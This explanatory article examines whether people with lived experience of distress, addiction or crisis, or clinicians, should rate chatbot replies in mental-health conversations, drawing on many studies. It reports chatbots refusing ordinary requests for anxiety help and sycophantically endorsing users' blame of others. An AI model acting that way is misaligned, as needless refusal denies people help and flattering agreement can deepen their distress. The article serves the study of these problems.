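# Recruiting annotators with lived experience of distress, addiction or crisis

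## What raters of emotional conversations do, and who they are now

Annotators, or raters, label, score or compare texts such as chatbot replies, and AI developers use their judgments to train or test models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the texts come from, or imitate, conversations with users who are suicidal, grieving, panicking or relapsing into drug use. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the weekly total above 900 million users, which at the earlier rate would mean about 1.35 million people a week.

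One proposal is to have people who have been through distress, addiction or crisis rate emotional conversations. Lived experience means having personally gone through a condition or event, and "living experience" means that it is still going on. A developer would screen for such raters by asking about their life history or checking a record of it. Some critics would rather hire clinicians. Others think life history is the wrong thing to select on. They would ask the person in distress, or use elicitation, which uses questions or a short written account to bring any rater's relevant experience to mind before labelling starts. Raters' own health is also a concern, because reading these conversations for hours may bring on secondary traumatic stress, which means trauma-like symptoms from exposure to other people's trauma.

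### From one choice to a changed chatbot

In an invented example, a user writes to a chatbot at one in the morning that she drank tonight after eleven months sober and has thrown it all away. The chatbot produces two candidate replies. In the first, which is warm and brief, it thanks her for telling it, says the eleven months still count, and asks whether she is safe. In the second, it lists a crisis line, a directory of recovery meetings and a clinic that opens at nine. A rater reads the message and both replies on a screen and clicks on the one they think is better, in this case the warm one.

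The click leaves a record with three parts: the message, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. This is a training pair. The developer collects many thousands of them and fits a reward model, a second model that takes in a message and a reply and puts out a single number, the score r. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first reply:

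P(warm preferred to list) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_warm − r_list))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the warm reply scores 1.2 and the list 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 69%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices more probable under the formula, which raises the score of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. One pair changes the model very little, but thousands of pairs that lean the same way lead it to score a general type of reply higher, such as short, warm replies when someone reports a relapse.

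The last step, reinforcement learning, changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes new replies to a large set of messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep it from changing too much. Raters don't need to see any of these replies. Afterward, the chatbot gives something closer to the warm answer both to the next person who relapses at night and to the heavy drinker who needed the clinic's number because stopping suddenly is dangerous.

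Anthropic, which makes Claude, outlines this route for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It rewards the model during training for appropriate answers, and defines what is appropriate using preference data from real people and data it generates from its own thinking about Claude's character.

Developers also use ratings for testing. They may ask raters to compare an old model's replies with a new one's, or use a few hundred human ratings to check an automated judge, a language model that then scores tens of thousands of replies. In the second case, a very large number of scores can depend on the judgment of a small group of people.

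### Whose idea of a good reply

The recipient is the person in distress to whom a reply is addressed. In the example, she is the woman who drank, and the rater is guessing what she would think of the reply. The recipient's standards are what she herself would count as a good reply, both at the time and later. At one in the morning she may want company and no advice. A week later she may wish the chatbot had pressed her to ring someone, or she may be grateful that it did not.

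How a person feels about each message can differ from how she feels about the whole conversation, in ways that matter for safety. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran conversations between chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. Risk was highest when otherwise supportive behaviour reinforced the user's vulnerability, such as reassuring somebody who cannot bear uncertainty. A recipient might like every message in such a conversation but regret the conversation as a whole. An instruction to "pick the better reply" doesn't tell the rater which of these judgments to use.

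A peer supporter helps others, with or without formal training, by drawing on their own experience of a similar difficulty, though people disagree about what the title requires. For rating purposes, peer supporters differ from people with lived experience alone because they have practice supporting others. A peer supporter who has relapsed, for example, has also talked with other people about their relapses.

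### The hot–cold empathy gap

People in a calm state tend to misjudge what they or others feel, want and do in a strongly emotional state, and vice versa. Psychologists call this the hot–cold empathy gap. In its founding work, *Out of Control*, the economist George Loewenstein (1996) grouped hunger, pain, fear, anger and drug craving as "visceral factors". He argued that they have an outsized effect on behaviour while they last, and that people give them too little weight at any other time.

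He labelled his seven propositions as tentative, and three of them bear on rating. One is that people underestimate how strongly such a state will drive their own future behaviour. Another is that, as time passes, they forget how strongly it drove their past behaviour, until even they start to find what they did puzzling. The third is that people make both errors about others too, so someone deciding on another person's behalf tends to give little weight to what that person is feeling.

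One of Loewenstein's main examples is a 1984 study of childbirth by Christensen-Szalanski. Most of the expectant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia, but most of them changed their minds once labour began to hurt. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, and Loewenstein concluded that experience does little to help people appreciate future pain. He saw the same pattern in addiction, where people who have been abstinent for a while believe they can use a little without relapsing. According to an account he cites, Alcoholics Anonymous counters this forgetting by exposing long-sober members to a steady stream of newcomers whose misery is fresh. This is a problem for recruiting raters on their history alone, because a rater who has been sober for ten years may appreciate the first night of sobriety only slightly better than a rater who never drank.

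*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a classic experiment that measured the gap in judgment between people in different physical states. Researchers approached people entering a campus gym for at least twenty minutes of hard exercise and offered them a bottle of water for completing a short survey. They randomly assigned people to take the survey before or after exercising. Participants read about three hikers lost without food or water and judged whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more. Of those surveyed before exercise, 57% said thirst, compared with 88% of those surveyed afterwards, when they were hot and thirsty themselves. When participants imagined themselves in the hikers' place, 61% said thirst before exercise and 92% after.

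In the study's statistical model, exercise changed people's view of the hikers only by changing their view of how they themselves would feel. They were judging strangers by projection, which means inferring another person's feelings or needs from one's own memory or present state.

The lost hiker in the gym study was hypothetical, so the study can't show which group predicted more accurately, but other experiments can. Van Boven and colleagues also asked people to predict whether somebody else would dance to "Super Freak" before an audience for five dollars, and compared the predictions with what people chose when they really faced the performance. Across several studies of this kind, people in a calm state overestimated how brave others would be. The review also cites a 2002 study of heroin addicts on maintenance treatment. Those who had just received their dose placed less value on an extra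 dose five days later than those who were still waiting for theirs. All of them had living experience of addiction, but an hour or so of relief was enough to change how much they valued the extra dose.

A rater at work is almost certain to be in the cold state. The message about the lost eleven months arrives on a weekday morning, between two other items, when the rater is rested and sober. Imagining the user's state takes time, and a rater paid by the item loses money by doing it. It is quicker to ask "which of these would I want?" and answer from one's own calm state. This is an inference from experiments on thirst, craving and stage fright, which did not measure judgments of written comfort. The gap also does not predict which reply a calm rater would wrongly favour. The list might look more useful at a desk than it does at one in the morning, or the warm reply might look sufficient to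 someone who has forgotten how strong the urge for a second drink can be.

### How far raters agree

Inter-rater agreement is how consistently raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters match, but some matches happen by chance. If two raters each choose the warm reply 80% of the time without reading anything, they will still agree on 68% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If those two raters agree on 75% of items, kappa is only 0.22. If each had chosen the warm reply half the time, the same 75% would give a kappa of 0.50. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical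 scores. On all three, 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean little better than chance. High agreement does not make raters right, because a group of calm people can share the same mistake about what it is like to relapse.

### Who does the rating

The raters whom developers and researchers describe for mental health conversations are mostly clinicians. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, helped with its October 2025 update by writing ideal replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or advising. Psychiatrists and psychologists in the group reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. OpenAI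 calls that fair, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have agreed by chance. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes how 100 mental health professionals evaluated AI replies to mental health questions.

"Clinician" can be a broad term. In the 2026 audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the clinicians were 27 medical doctors recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research participants. Twenty-four were in the United Kingdom and three in the United States, and the researchers checked each licence number by hand against the professional registries. The doctors were recruited to check the automated scores from SIM-VAIL, a system in which one language model plays a user with, say, depression or mania and talks to one of nine commercial chatbots for up to ten turns, while another model scores the chatbot's replies for risk. The audit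 produced 810 conversations and 6,329 exchanges.

| Specialty disclosed | Doctors |
|---|---|
| Family medicine or general practice | 6 |
| Non-specialist doctor | 3 |
| Anaesthesiology | 1 |
| None disclosed | 17 |

The study doesn't identify any of the doctors as psychiatrists, though some of the 17 may be. But three clinical psychiatrists among the authors wrote the user profiles, and one of them scored a third of the conversations.

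Each doctor saw single exchanges, made up of one user message and one reply, and rated how realistic the message was and how safe the reply was "from a mental health perspective". A typical session covered 16 exchanges in 22 minutes, or about 80 seconds each. Each session paid a flat $65, or about $177 an hour at that pace. This is far more than piecework at pennies an item, though a flat fee still rewards working quickly.

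The doctors' safety ratings matched one another only loosely. The correlation between two doctors on the same exchange was 0.41, even after the researchers removed each doctor's general tendency to score high or low, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.31. The automated judge correlated with individual doctors at 0.49, and the paper concludes that it is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. The figures support that conclusion, but the doctors' agreement with one another was a low standard to meet. The doctors also found the simulated users convincing, rating their realism 4.15 out of 5 on average. People who have sent such messages in earnest might have been better judges of that. Microsoft AI, whose parent company makes the Copilot chatbot, paid for the rating study, and the senior author works there.

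### Raters or advisers

A doctor can also have been depressed or addicted, so clinicians and people with lived experience overlap by an unknown amount. OpenAI and Anthropic do not report recruiting raters because of such a history. They mention people with lived experience only as advisers, research subjects or members of research teams.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a council of researchers and experts whose role is to advise. In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered up to $2 million in research grants, and one suggested topic was what people with lived experience find safe, supportive or harmful in a chatbot. OpenAI said it was particularly interested in teams that join technical researchers with mental health experts or people with lived experience. A funded team could well ask such people to rate replies, but that would be the team's decision. OpenAI's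 *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) uses stronger language, calling it essential that those with lived experience shape the work. OpenAI plans to convene them and listen. Here the group also includes parents, caregivers and teachers, most of whom will know a teenager's crisis only as observers. The same announcement counts more than 260 mental health experts who help to improve ChatGPT's replies.

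Anthropic says that its preference data comes from real people but doesn't say who they are. Some may have relapsed or been suicidal, but nothing suggests that the company chose them for that reason. Anthropic also says that in-house experts help decide how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations. It works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), which is convening clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts to share guidance on Claude's replies. Anthropic expects this guidance to inform training and evaluation, so these people may influence the standard that raters apply without rating anything themselves.

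IASP's taskforce on AI is similar. According to IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, its members come from research, clinical practice, lived experience and policy, and people with lived experience are meant to shape every area of its work: an evidence library, policy and guidance, global equity, and research integrity. The list does not include judging chatbot replies. Guidance for researchers tends to be just as general. UMass Chan Medical School's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026) recommends including people who have experienced suicidal despair in the "design and development" of AI tools, which may or may not include rating.

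People with lived experience do have a role in answering the helplines to which users are referred. When Claude's safeguards detect possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to helplines, and Anthropic notes that the people who answer may include counsellors, volunteers or individuals with relevant lived experience. If the woman in the example calls the crisis line on the list, she may speak to someone who has also relapsed.

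## The case for recruiting people who have been through it

AI developers have begun to seek advice from people who have been suicidal or in crisis. There are three arguments for also hiring such people as raters. The argument from knowledge is that someone who has been in such a state notices how a phrase affects a person in it. The argument from priorities is that people who live with a condition may value things that professionals overlook. The argument from legitimacy is that those affected should help set the standard. These arguments are independent. If raters who had relapsed proved no better than anyone else at guessing what the woman in the relapse example wanted, the argument from knowledge would fail, but she would have just as strong a claim to a say in how chatbots answer people like her.

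### Noticing what a phrase does

Peer specialists, who are employed as peer supporters, give some of the most detailed versions of the knowledge argument. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 people who use their services, all at one organisation in New Jersey. They showed participants comic strips about a language model that suggests resources and next steps during support sessions, and asked what could go wrong.

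One specialist warned that the clinical term "suicidal ideation" can be triggering, and that people disengage when a response doesn't fit their current state. Another said that a question about looking after your physical health may upset someone who doesn't know whether they will eat tomorrow. Advice to sleep eight hours doesn't help someone who is worried about where to sleep. A third complained of referrals to services a town or two away with no bus route, which could easily describe the clinic in the relapse example. A rater who checks only for accuracy and politeness would pass replies with any of these problems.

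This knowledge justifies recruiting raters only if they keep it after returning to a calm state, and Loewenstein's examples from childbirth and addiction suggest that much of it fades. It also has to apply to other people, since a rater who once hated being asked whether she was safe may mark down a question that most people find a relief. Finally, it has to affect a judgment as small as choosing between two replies. Peer specialists may meet the first two conditions better than people who have only their own history, because they keep meeting others who are currently in distress, addiction or crisis. Experiments are needed to find out whether shared experience makes anyone more accurate, since the workshops did not test it.

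Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, make a related argument that requires less of the rater. Their raters read 1,296 health questions from patients and decided whether each called for an emotional reaction, or for some sign that the doctor understood the patient's situation. The researchers chose raters with no clinical training, arguing that the patient will judge a reply's empathy and that lay people's perspective is closer to the patient's. They cite research in which clinicians missed 70% to 90% of the opportunities for empathy in their conversations, and other work in which patients and doctors disagreed about how empathetic the doctor had been.

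The argument is weak where it assumes that a rater who is not a clinician is close to the patient. The study's only two raters were a computer science graduate and a linguistics graduate in Pakistan, and it reports nothing about their own illnesses. No patients checked their labels. The raters also missed some serious cases. GPT-4o's labels for the same questions often marked a need for an emotional reaction to grave symptoms where both raters had marked none. When the researchers reviewed 25 of these cases, they agreed with GPT-4o's label in 40%, including one about complications after a liver transplant. Somebody who had been through a transplant would probably have recognised the need in that case. So the study gives some reason to look for raters who have had the experience, but less reason to think that a lack of medical training is enough.

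### Stigma as seen by people who use drugs

The most direct evidence on experience and labelling concerns social media posts, not chatbot replies. In *Lived Experience Matters* (2024), Giorgi, Bellew and colleagues asked whether people with experience of drug use see stigma where others do not. From 1.66 billion Reddit comments written in 2019, they kept those with a drug-related keyword and drew 5,000 at random. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled them in batches of 20 for $2.50 a batch. The workers decided whether each comment was really about drugs and, if so, whether it contained stigmatising language. Up to three workers' labels counted for each comment.

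Before labelling, the workers answered two questions: how many times in the past 30 days they had used an illegal drug, or a prescription medication for non-medical reasons, and whether anyone close to them had ever had treatment or attended a support group for a drug or alcohol problem. Giorgi and colleagues count any such drug use, or a yes to the second question, as lived experience, which only loosely matches addiction or recovery. Someone who took a friend's Adderall last weekend would count as experienced. A person who has been off heroin for five years would answer "zero" to the first question. The woman who drank after eleven months sober would not count through her own drinking, because the first question leaves out alcohol.

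The researchers dropped workers who failed an attention check, skipped questions or left early, which left 9,392 labels from 565 people. Of these, 65% were "stigmatising". Workers who had used drugs in the past month chose that label significantly more often than those who had not, and so did workers who knew someone who had been in treatment. Gender and race made no significant difference.

A group of 165 workers had called at least 95% of their comments stigmatising. Giorgi and colleagues removed them before training a model because they unbalanced the data, and the share of stigmatising labels fell to 47%. From the counts in the paper it is possible to work out who these people were:

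| Drug use in past 30 days | Workers before removal | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 369 | 157 | 43% |
| No | 196 | 8 | 4% |

The researchers think these workers were sincere because they passed the attention check and did not say that every comment was about drugs, and because careless workers should turn up equally in every group. But the attention check was an invented comment about a "crackhead" burglar, and the right answer to both questions was yes. A worker who clicked yes to nearly everything would have passed, and might also have falsely reported using drugs. In this sample 65% reported using drugs in the past month, whereas the paper's own figure for Americans aged 12 and over is 22% for 2021. Online workers may well use more drugs than average, but a threefold difference is large. Some of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from inattention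 rather than experience.

Agreement among the raters was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 overall, 0.31 among workers who had not used drugs and 0.09 among those who had. People with recent experience flagged more comments but hardly agreed on which ones. That may be because stigma is personal, as Giorgi and colleagues conclude, or because some careless workers remained. Either way, a developer who hired one such rater would learn little about how another would rate the same comments.

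### Jury learning

The usual way to train a classifier on such data is to use the majority label for each comment, which discards the minority's view. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps that view by predicting how each rater would label a comment.

The model in the stigma study predicts a given rater's answer from three kinds of input. The first is the text, which a language model called BERTweet turns into a string of numbers. The second is five facts about the rater: age, whether they are female, whether they are African American, whether they know someone who has been in treatment, and how often they used drugs in the past 30 days. The third is a code for the individual rater, which lets the model learn that person's habits. A neural network combines all three, so it can pick up patterns such as a certain kind of rater reacting to a certain kind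 of word.

Once the model is trained, a developer can decide who sits on the jury, for example by giving eight of twelve seats to people who use drugs. The program draws twelve of the real raters to match, predicts how each would vote on a new comment, and labels the comment stigmatising if at least seven vote yes. Giorgi and colleagues ran 10,000 random juries of each make-up on each of 10,000 new comments. The more seats they gave to people who used drugs, or who knew someone who had been in treatment, the more comments the juries labelled stigmatising. Extra seats for women or African Americans made only a slight difference. None of the jurors read these comments, so the results depend on how accurately the model predicted their votes.

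The models' predictive performance, measured by AUC, was modest. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "stigmatising" label above a randomly chosen "not stigmatising" one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| What the model had | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.59 |
| Text and facts about the rater | 0.64 |
| Text, facts about the rater and the rater's identity | 0.69 |

Half of the rise from 0.59 to 0.69, a gain of 17%, came from knowing which individual was rating, although the paper's abstract credits all of it to demographics. The model was also given the five facts together, so nobody can tell how much the two about drugs contributed. A much simpler model that counted words reached 0.67 with the same five facts. BERTweet was a small model even when it was new, and the scores are now of historical interest. The idea of choosing a jury remains more useful, because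 it makes the developer state whose judgment should count.

The 2023 preprint by Giorgi and colleagues had the same sample and the same 0.69. The published version adds agreement figures to the labelling results. These figures change how to read the preprint's main finding, that experienced raters see more stigma, because they show how little those raters agree on where it is.

The words in the comments do not show what the extra labels mean. Juries of users and juries of non-users both tended to see stigma in swearing, in talk about "they" and "people", and in the word "addicts". The words "I", "weed", "coke" and "acid" were associated with the comments on which the two kinds of jury differed. People who use drugs may hear contempt in comments that others find neutral. But those words are also the most common ones in ordinary drug talk, and ordinary drug talk would get extra labels if some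 raters were clicking yes too freely.

In the study, people with different experience gave different labels. The study did not compare either group's labels with recipients' own ratings, so it cannot show that the experienced raters were right. The researchers also note that asking about drug use before the labelling may have influenced the labels. Another study, of harm labels, found that screening raters for experience did not change the labels.

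### Valuing what professionals overlook

One argument for recruiting people who live with a condition is that they look for different things in a reply than professionals, who look mainly for danger and clinical error. This argument doesn't depend on raters knowing what other people are thinking. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2025) complained that discussion of the harms of mental health chatbots was mostly top-down and driven by expert opinion. They built a chatbot called Zenny on GPT-4o and interviewed 17 people with depression while the participants used it.

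Participants worked through up to four written scenarios rather than their own crises: setting small goals, telling a trusted person about depression, leaving the house more often, and changing therapists. In the journal version, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues group what participants said into three themes.

People with lived experience can judge whether advice is usable, which is different from whether it is true. The chatbot Zenny told a woman with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, to stay active. It told another to look for a therapist on her insurer's website. She knew from experience that the site would list everyone in the network, good or bad. A clinician could reasonably have approved both replies. Several participants wanted the chatbot to ask about them before listing advice, and one said he would trust advice more after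 such questions, even if it was the same generic advice.

The second theme is comfort and its limits. One participant described Zenny as "having a peer support person in your pocket", and another liked not worrying about being judged, as she did with friends and even a therapist. Others said a computer could not replace a person who is worried about you. The third theme is the conflict between wanting tailored advice and not wanting to share private information. Some participants protected themselves by asking vaguer questions, which also makes the answers vaguer. The preprint listed five values, including crisis management, the one closest to the conversations that worry developers most. In the journal version, crisis management is no longer a separate theme.

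*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems, all of whom said a chatbot had affected them badly. It analysed 290 incidents, about 70% of them with ChatGPT. The effects interfered with the person's daily activities in 51% of incidents and lasted up to a year or longer in 7.6%. The researchers used these accounts to build a taxonomy of 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 kinds of psychological harm and 15 features of the user's situation that make harm more likely or worse.

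Experts commonly list some of these behaviours, such as misinformation and bias. Others can look harmless to someone reading the conversation. One person asked for ways to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot's poorly explained refusal made the anxiety worse. Another described a problem with a friend, and the chatbot dismissed it with constant cheerfulness. A third asked for help with obsessive-compulsive disorder and felt guilty after the chatbot explained its causes. The researchers also found that the same behaviour could do different harm to different people. In stories they assembled from several responses, a harmful suggestion makes a restless but stable man trust the chatbot less, but leads a woman struggling with her body image to physical harm.

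These priorities support recruitment only if professionals miss them, recipients widely share them, and raters can tell from the text whether a reply meets them. A rater can reward a reply that asks a question before offering advice, but has no influence over where the company stores the chat. The evidence on whether professionals miss these priorities is indirect, because neither project had clinicians judge the same conversations. Yoo and colleagues also note that their participants rarely raised algorithmic bias, which experts worry about a great deal, so a panel made up only of people with lived experience might have blind spots of its own.

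People with lived experience also don't all want the same thing. Chandra and colleagues took their taxonomy to seven advisers with experience of mental health problems, who wanted chatbots to begin with empathy and then ask questions instead of assuming what the user wants. One adviser thought that chatbots should refuse to give medical advice, and that only a model built specifically for mental health should talk to people about it. But refusal is one of the behaviours that survey respondents said had hurt them. Two raters with these views would choose opposite replies to the same message, each drawing on experience.

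How the researchers recruited participants also shaped what they heard. The 17 people who tried Zenny had all used chatbots before, and Yoo and colleagues were struck by how much more excited these participants were than the experts. The survey included only people whom a chatbot had harmed. A developer who recruited from the first group would probably get raters who reward warmth, while one who recruited from the second would probably get raters who are quick to penalize a careless phrase.

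### A say in the standard

Peer-run organisations grew out of a movement of psychiatric patients and former patients who objected to others deciding what was good for them. One of the specialists in New Jersey quoted the movement's principle, "Nothing about us without us", to Peng and colleagues and applied it to AI: "we need to be involved in the testing and training from the beginning". That would include teaching the model never to call people "patients". The participants wanted both specialists and service users to audit any system before and after its release. The researchers call this idea "lived-experience-in-the-loop" and object that the more familiar phrase, "human in the loop", doesn't specify which human should be involved.

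One argument for recruiting people with lived experience is that the results of the annotation affect them. It would hold even if they were found to be no more accurate than other raters. Tenants can likewise claim a seat on a housing board because they live in the building and the board's decisions affect them, even if they are no better at surveying than the other members.

The argument for recruiting these raters depends on whether their ratings set the standard. If they are told only to pick the better reply, their choices help decide what "better" means, and the argument applies in full. If the developer gives them detailed guidelines and rejects raters who depart from them, the guidelines set the standard. People with lived experience would then gain more from helping to write the guidelines than from applying them at piece rates. Hiring them as raters could even do some harm, because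 their involvement would lend credibility to a standard they had no power to change.

The raters also need some claim to speak for the people affected. The seven advisers to Chandra and colleagues had one, because the researchers' advisory board had chosen its members for their work representing communities of several thousand people. Someone who labels 20 posts for $2.50 represents nobody else. The peer specialists told Peng and colleagues that their authority comes from shared responsibility and from showing up for a particular person, who can see who they are and decide whether to trust them. A rater working alone on an anonymous message has no such relationship, and the recipient will never know that the rater exists. That leaves raters with lived experience a right to be consulted, which is a good reason to include them but doesn't make any one of their ratings correct.

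### Who counts as having been through it

All three arguments depend on finding the right people, and the studies found them in very different ways.

| Study | People | Recruited through | Experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giorgi and colleagues | 565 workers, 400 of them for the model | Amazon Mechanical Turk | None; two questions recorded it |
| Yoo and colleagues | 17 interviewees | ResearchMatch, a US registry of health research volunteers | A clinician's diagnosis of major depression |
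| Chandra and colleagues, survey | 283 respondents | Mostly UserTesting, a site for product feedback | Self-described mental health experience, and harm from a chatbot |
| Chandra and colleagues, workshops | 7 advisers | A standing advisory board | Self-described mental health experience, and a role representing others |
| Peng and colleagues | 16 peer specialists, 10 service users | One peer-run organisation | Working there as a peer, or using its services |
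| Randhawa and colleagues | 2 raters | University departments | None |

A developer would have to choose among these tests, and each admits a different group. Requiring a diagnosis gives some assurance that the condition was real, but it excludes people who never saw a clinician. That could be most people with an addiction, since Giorgi and colleagues cite a figure that 94% of Americans with a substance use disorder go without treatment. Asking people to describe themselves excludes fewer, but anyone who wants the money can claim the experience. Chandra and colleagues stopped recruiting on Prolific, the marketplace where the 2026 audit recruited its doctors, because of the quality of the responses.

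Hiring peer specialists avoids much of this, since an employer has already vetted them. The 16 in New Jersey had been involved in peer support for an average of six years. Peer specialists have also recovered well enough to hold a demanding job, and their memories of their worst periods may be old. The service users had probably been through such periods more recently, but Peng and colleagues reached them through the specialists' contacts, so the study was less likely to include anyone who had tried peer support and disliked it.

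## The case for clinicians as the judges

People who have been through a crisis can often say which replies would have comforted them. The argument for clinicians is that comfort can do harm the recipient doesn't notice, so the recipient might rate a harmful reply highly. Suppose the woman who drank after eleven months sober adds that her sister hasn't rung because she has given up on her. A reply that calls the sister heartless would feel loyal but would leave the woman with one fewer person to turn to that night. Someone who dreads crowds may be relieved to hear that staying in is fine, then find it harder to go out the following week. Someone who thinks the neighbours are spying may feel believed at last when a chatbot agrees.

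A rater with the same history as the recipient might also favor an answer that brings relief but makes the condition worse, because they remember wanting that answer. Clinicians have usually followed many people over months or years, and they learn to look for this kind of relief, such as the reassurance that Weilnhammer and colleagues saw chatbots give to simulated users who could not bear uncertainty. On this view, lived experience may make a rater better at predicting what a recipient will like, but developers should not reward answers for being liked.

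### Comfort that agrees too much

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, turned this worry into something they could measure. They sorted what a supportive reply does into three kinds of behaviour:

- Soothe: comforting the user, for example by calling a feeling understandable or affirming the user's worth.
- Reframe: offering another way to see the situation, explaining the user's reaction, or gently questioning whom they blame.
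- Endorse: agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who is at fault, or raising the emotional temperature.

One of their examples of endorsement is "They clearly don't respect you", which presents a guess about somebody's motives as a fact.

The first of three studies used 2,991 posts from Reddit communities for venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored 8,930 of the replies. The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the default ones, but the friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the reverse. The share of replies that stated a guess about motives or the future as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist. Endorsement was almost unrelated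 to soothing, with a correlation of 0.04, so a rater could not detect endorsement from a reply's warmth.

The second study checked the automated scores against human ones. Two clinically trained coders from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies without knowing which persona had produced them. Both language models matched the coders' average fairly well, with kappas between 0.63 and 0.72 across the three behaviours. For the third study, 94 American adults recruited on Prolific each read one post and its three replies, and about three people rated each reply. The table compares the Prolific raters' majority verdicts with the coders' scores in cases where both coders agreed.

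| Behaviour | Kappa between the two coders | Present, and lay raters found it | Absent, and lay raters said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters had no clear preference among the personas. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the friend persona 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73. They found the friend slightly more desirable, but the differences were not statistically significant. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings would get almost no signal that the friend's habit of agreeing is a problem.

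The evidence that ordinary people can't recognize endorsement is weaker than the title suggests. The 60% figure is 18 cases out of 30, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%. Lay raters also did little better at spotting reframing. The coders themselves often disagreed about endorsement. The lay raters' average score agreed with the coders' average about as well (0.41) as the coders agreed with each other (0.40), although averaging raises the first figure by reducing individual error. The scoring instructions may have added to the confusion, because coders rated the strength of endorsement only after marking it as present, yet the lowest rating was "no endorsement".

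The lay raters were also not users but readers of other people's posts, and Chi and colleagues did not select them for having been through anything similar. Someone who had once lost a friend after a chatbot took their side might spot endorsement faster than a counsellor. The researchers did not measure effects on wellbeing, and they accept that endorsement can be right, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly. Their results give a good reason not to rely on overall preference, but they don't show that people with lived experience would miss what clinicians see.

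### Peer supporters by a clinician's standard

*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) comes closer to comparing the two groups. In this Singapore study, 12 trained peer supporters each chatted for about half an hour with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. After each of the client's messages, the program suggested three replies, which the supporters could use, edit or ignore. Five mental health professionals (a clinical psychologist, three counsellors and a medical social worker) then reviewed recordings of two conversations each, ten in all.

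The professionals praised the supporters for paraphrasing, for telling clients that their feelings were normal, and in one case for mentioning personal ways of coping without taking over the conversation. They often complained that advice came too early. When a client wrote of wanting to "escape from all these", one supporter went straight to solutions and missed a chance to find out whether the client was at risk. Advocates of clinical judgment worry about this kind of mistake. Another supporter wrote "I am just like you too", which seemed ill-suited to a client with so little energy. The professionals also thought eight of the conversations demanded too much of the client. One supporter's messages were so long and sounded so scripted that the reviewer wondered whether a machine had written them.

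These criticisms are about how the supporters wrote, and rating is a different task. A person who gives advice too soon in a live conversation might still recognise the better of two finished replies. The supporters' use of the suggestions is the closest thing in the study to rating, and the evidence from it is mixed. One professional thought a supporter had passed over better suggestions, while another praised a supporter for writing something more sensitive instead of using them.

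The two groups used the same scales only when they scored the simulated client. In five of the ten conversations, they disagreed about whether it seemed natural (kappa −0.09, slightly worse than chance). One supporter gave it the top score of 7 for realism, and the professional who watched the recording gave it 3. Nobody could settle who was right, because there was no real client to ask. Only one professional reviewed each conversation, so a difference between professions is hard to separate from a difference between two people. The professionals also did not always agree on good practice. They warned against stock phrases such as "I understand", but one praised a supporter for writing "I totally get how you're feeling". Sim and colleagues chose the supporters for their training and practice in giving support, and in Southeast Asia the role doesn't always require lived experience.

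Welivita and Pu (2022), in *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, compared many more replies. Half of the conversations came from CounselChat, a website where counsellors answer questions from the public, and half from Reddit forums where peers reply. Twelve trained counsellors labelled 17,261 sentences using an adapted version of the coding system for motivational interviewing. This style of counselling, common in addiction treatment, draws out a person's own reasons to change. The coding system favours some types of statement, such as affirming the client or asking permission before giving advice, and discourages others, such as confronting the client, giving orders or advising without permission.

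The paper compares raw counts, but the counsellors' replies contained about a third more sentences. Dividing the counts by the number of labelled sentences gives a fairer comparison.

| Type of sentence | Counsellors | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Talking about oneself | 1.8% | 16.9% |
| Sympathy or compassion | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Affirming | 4.4% | 7.2% |
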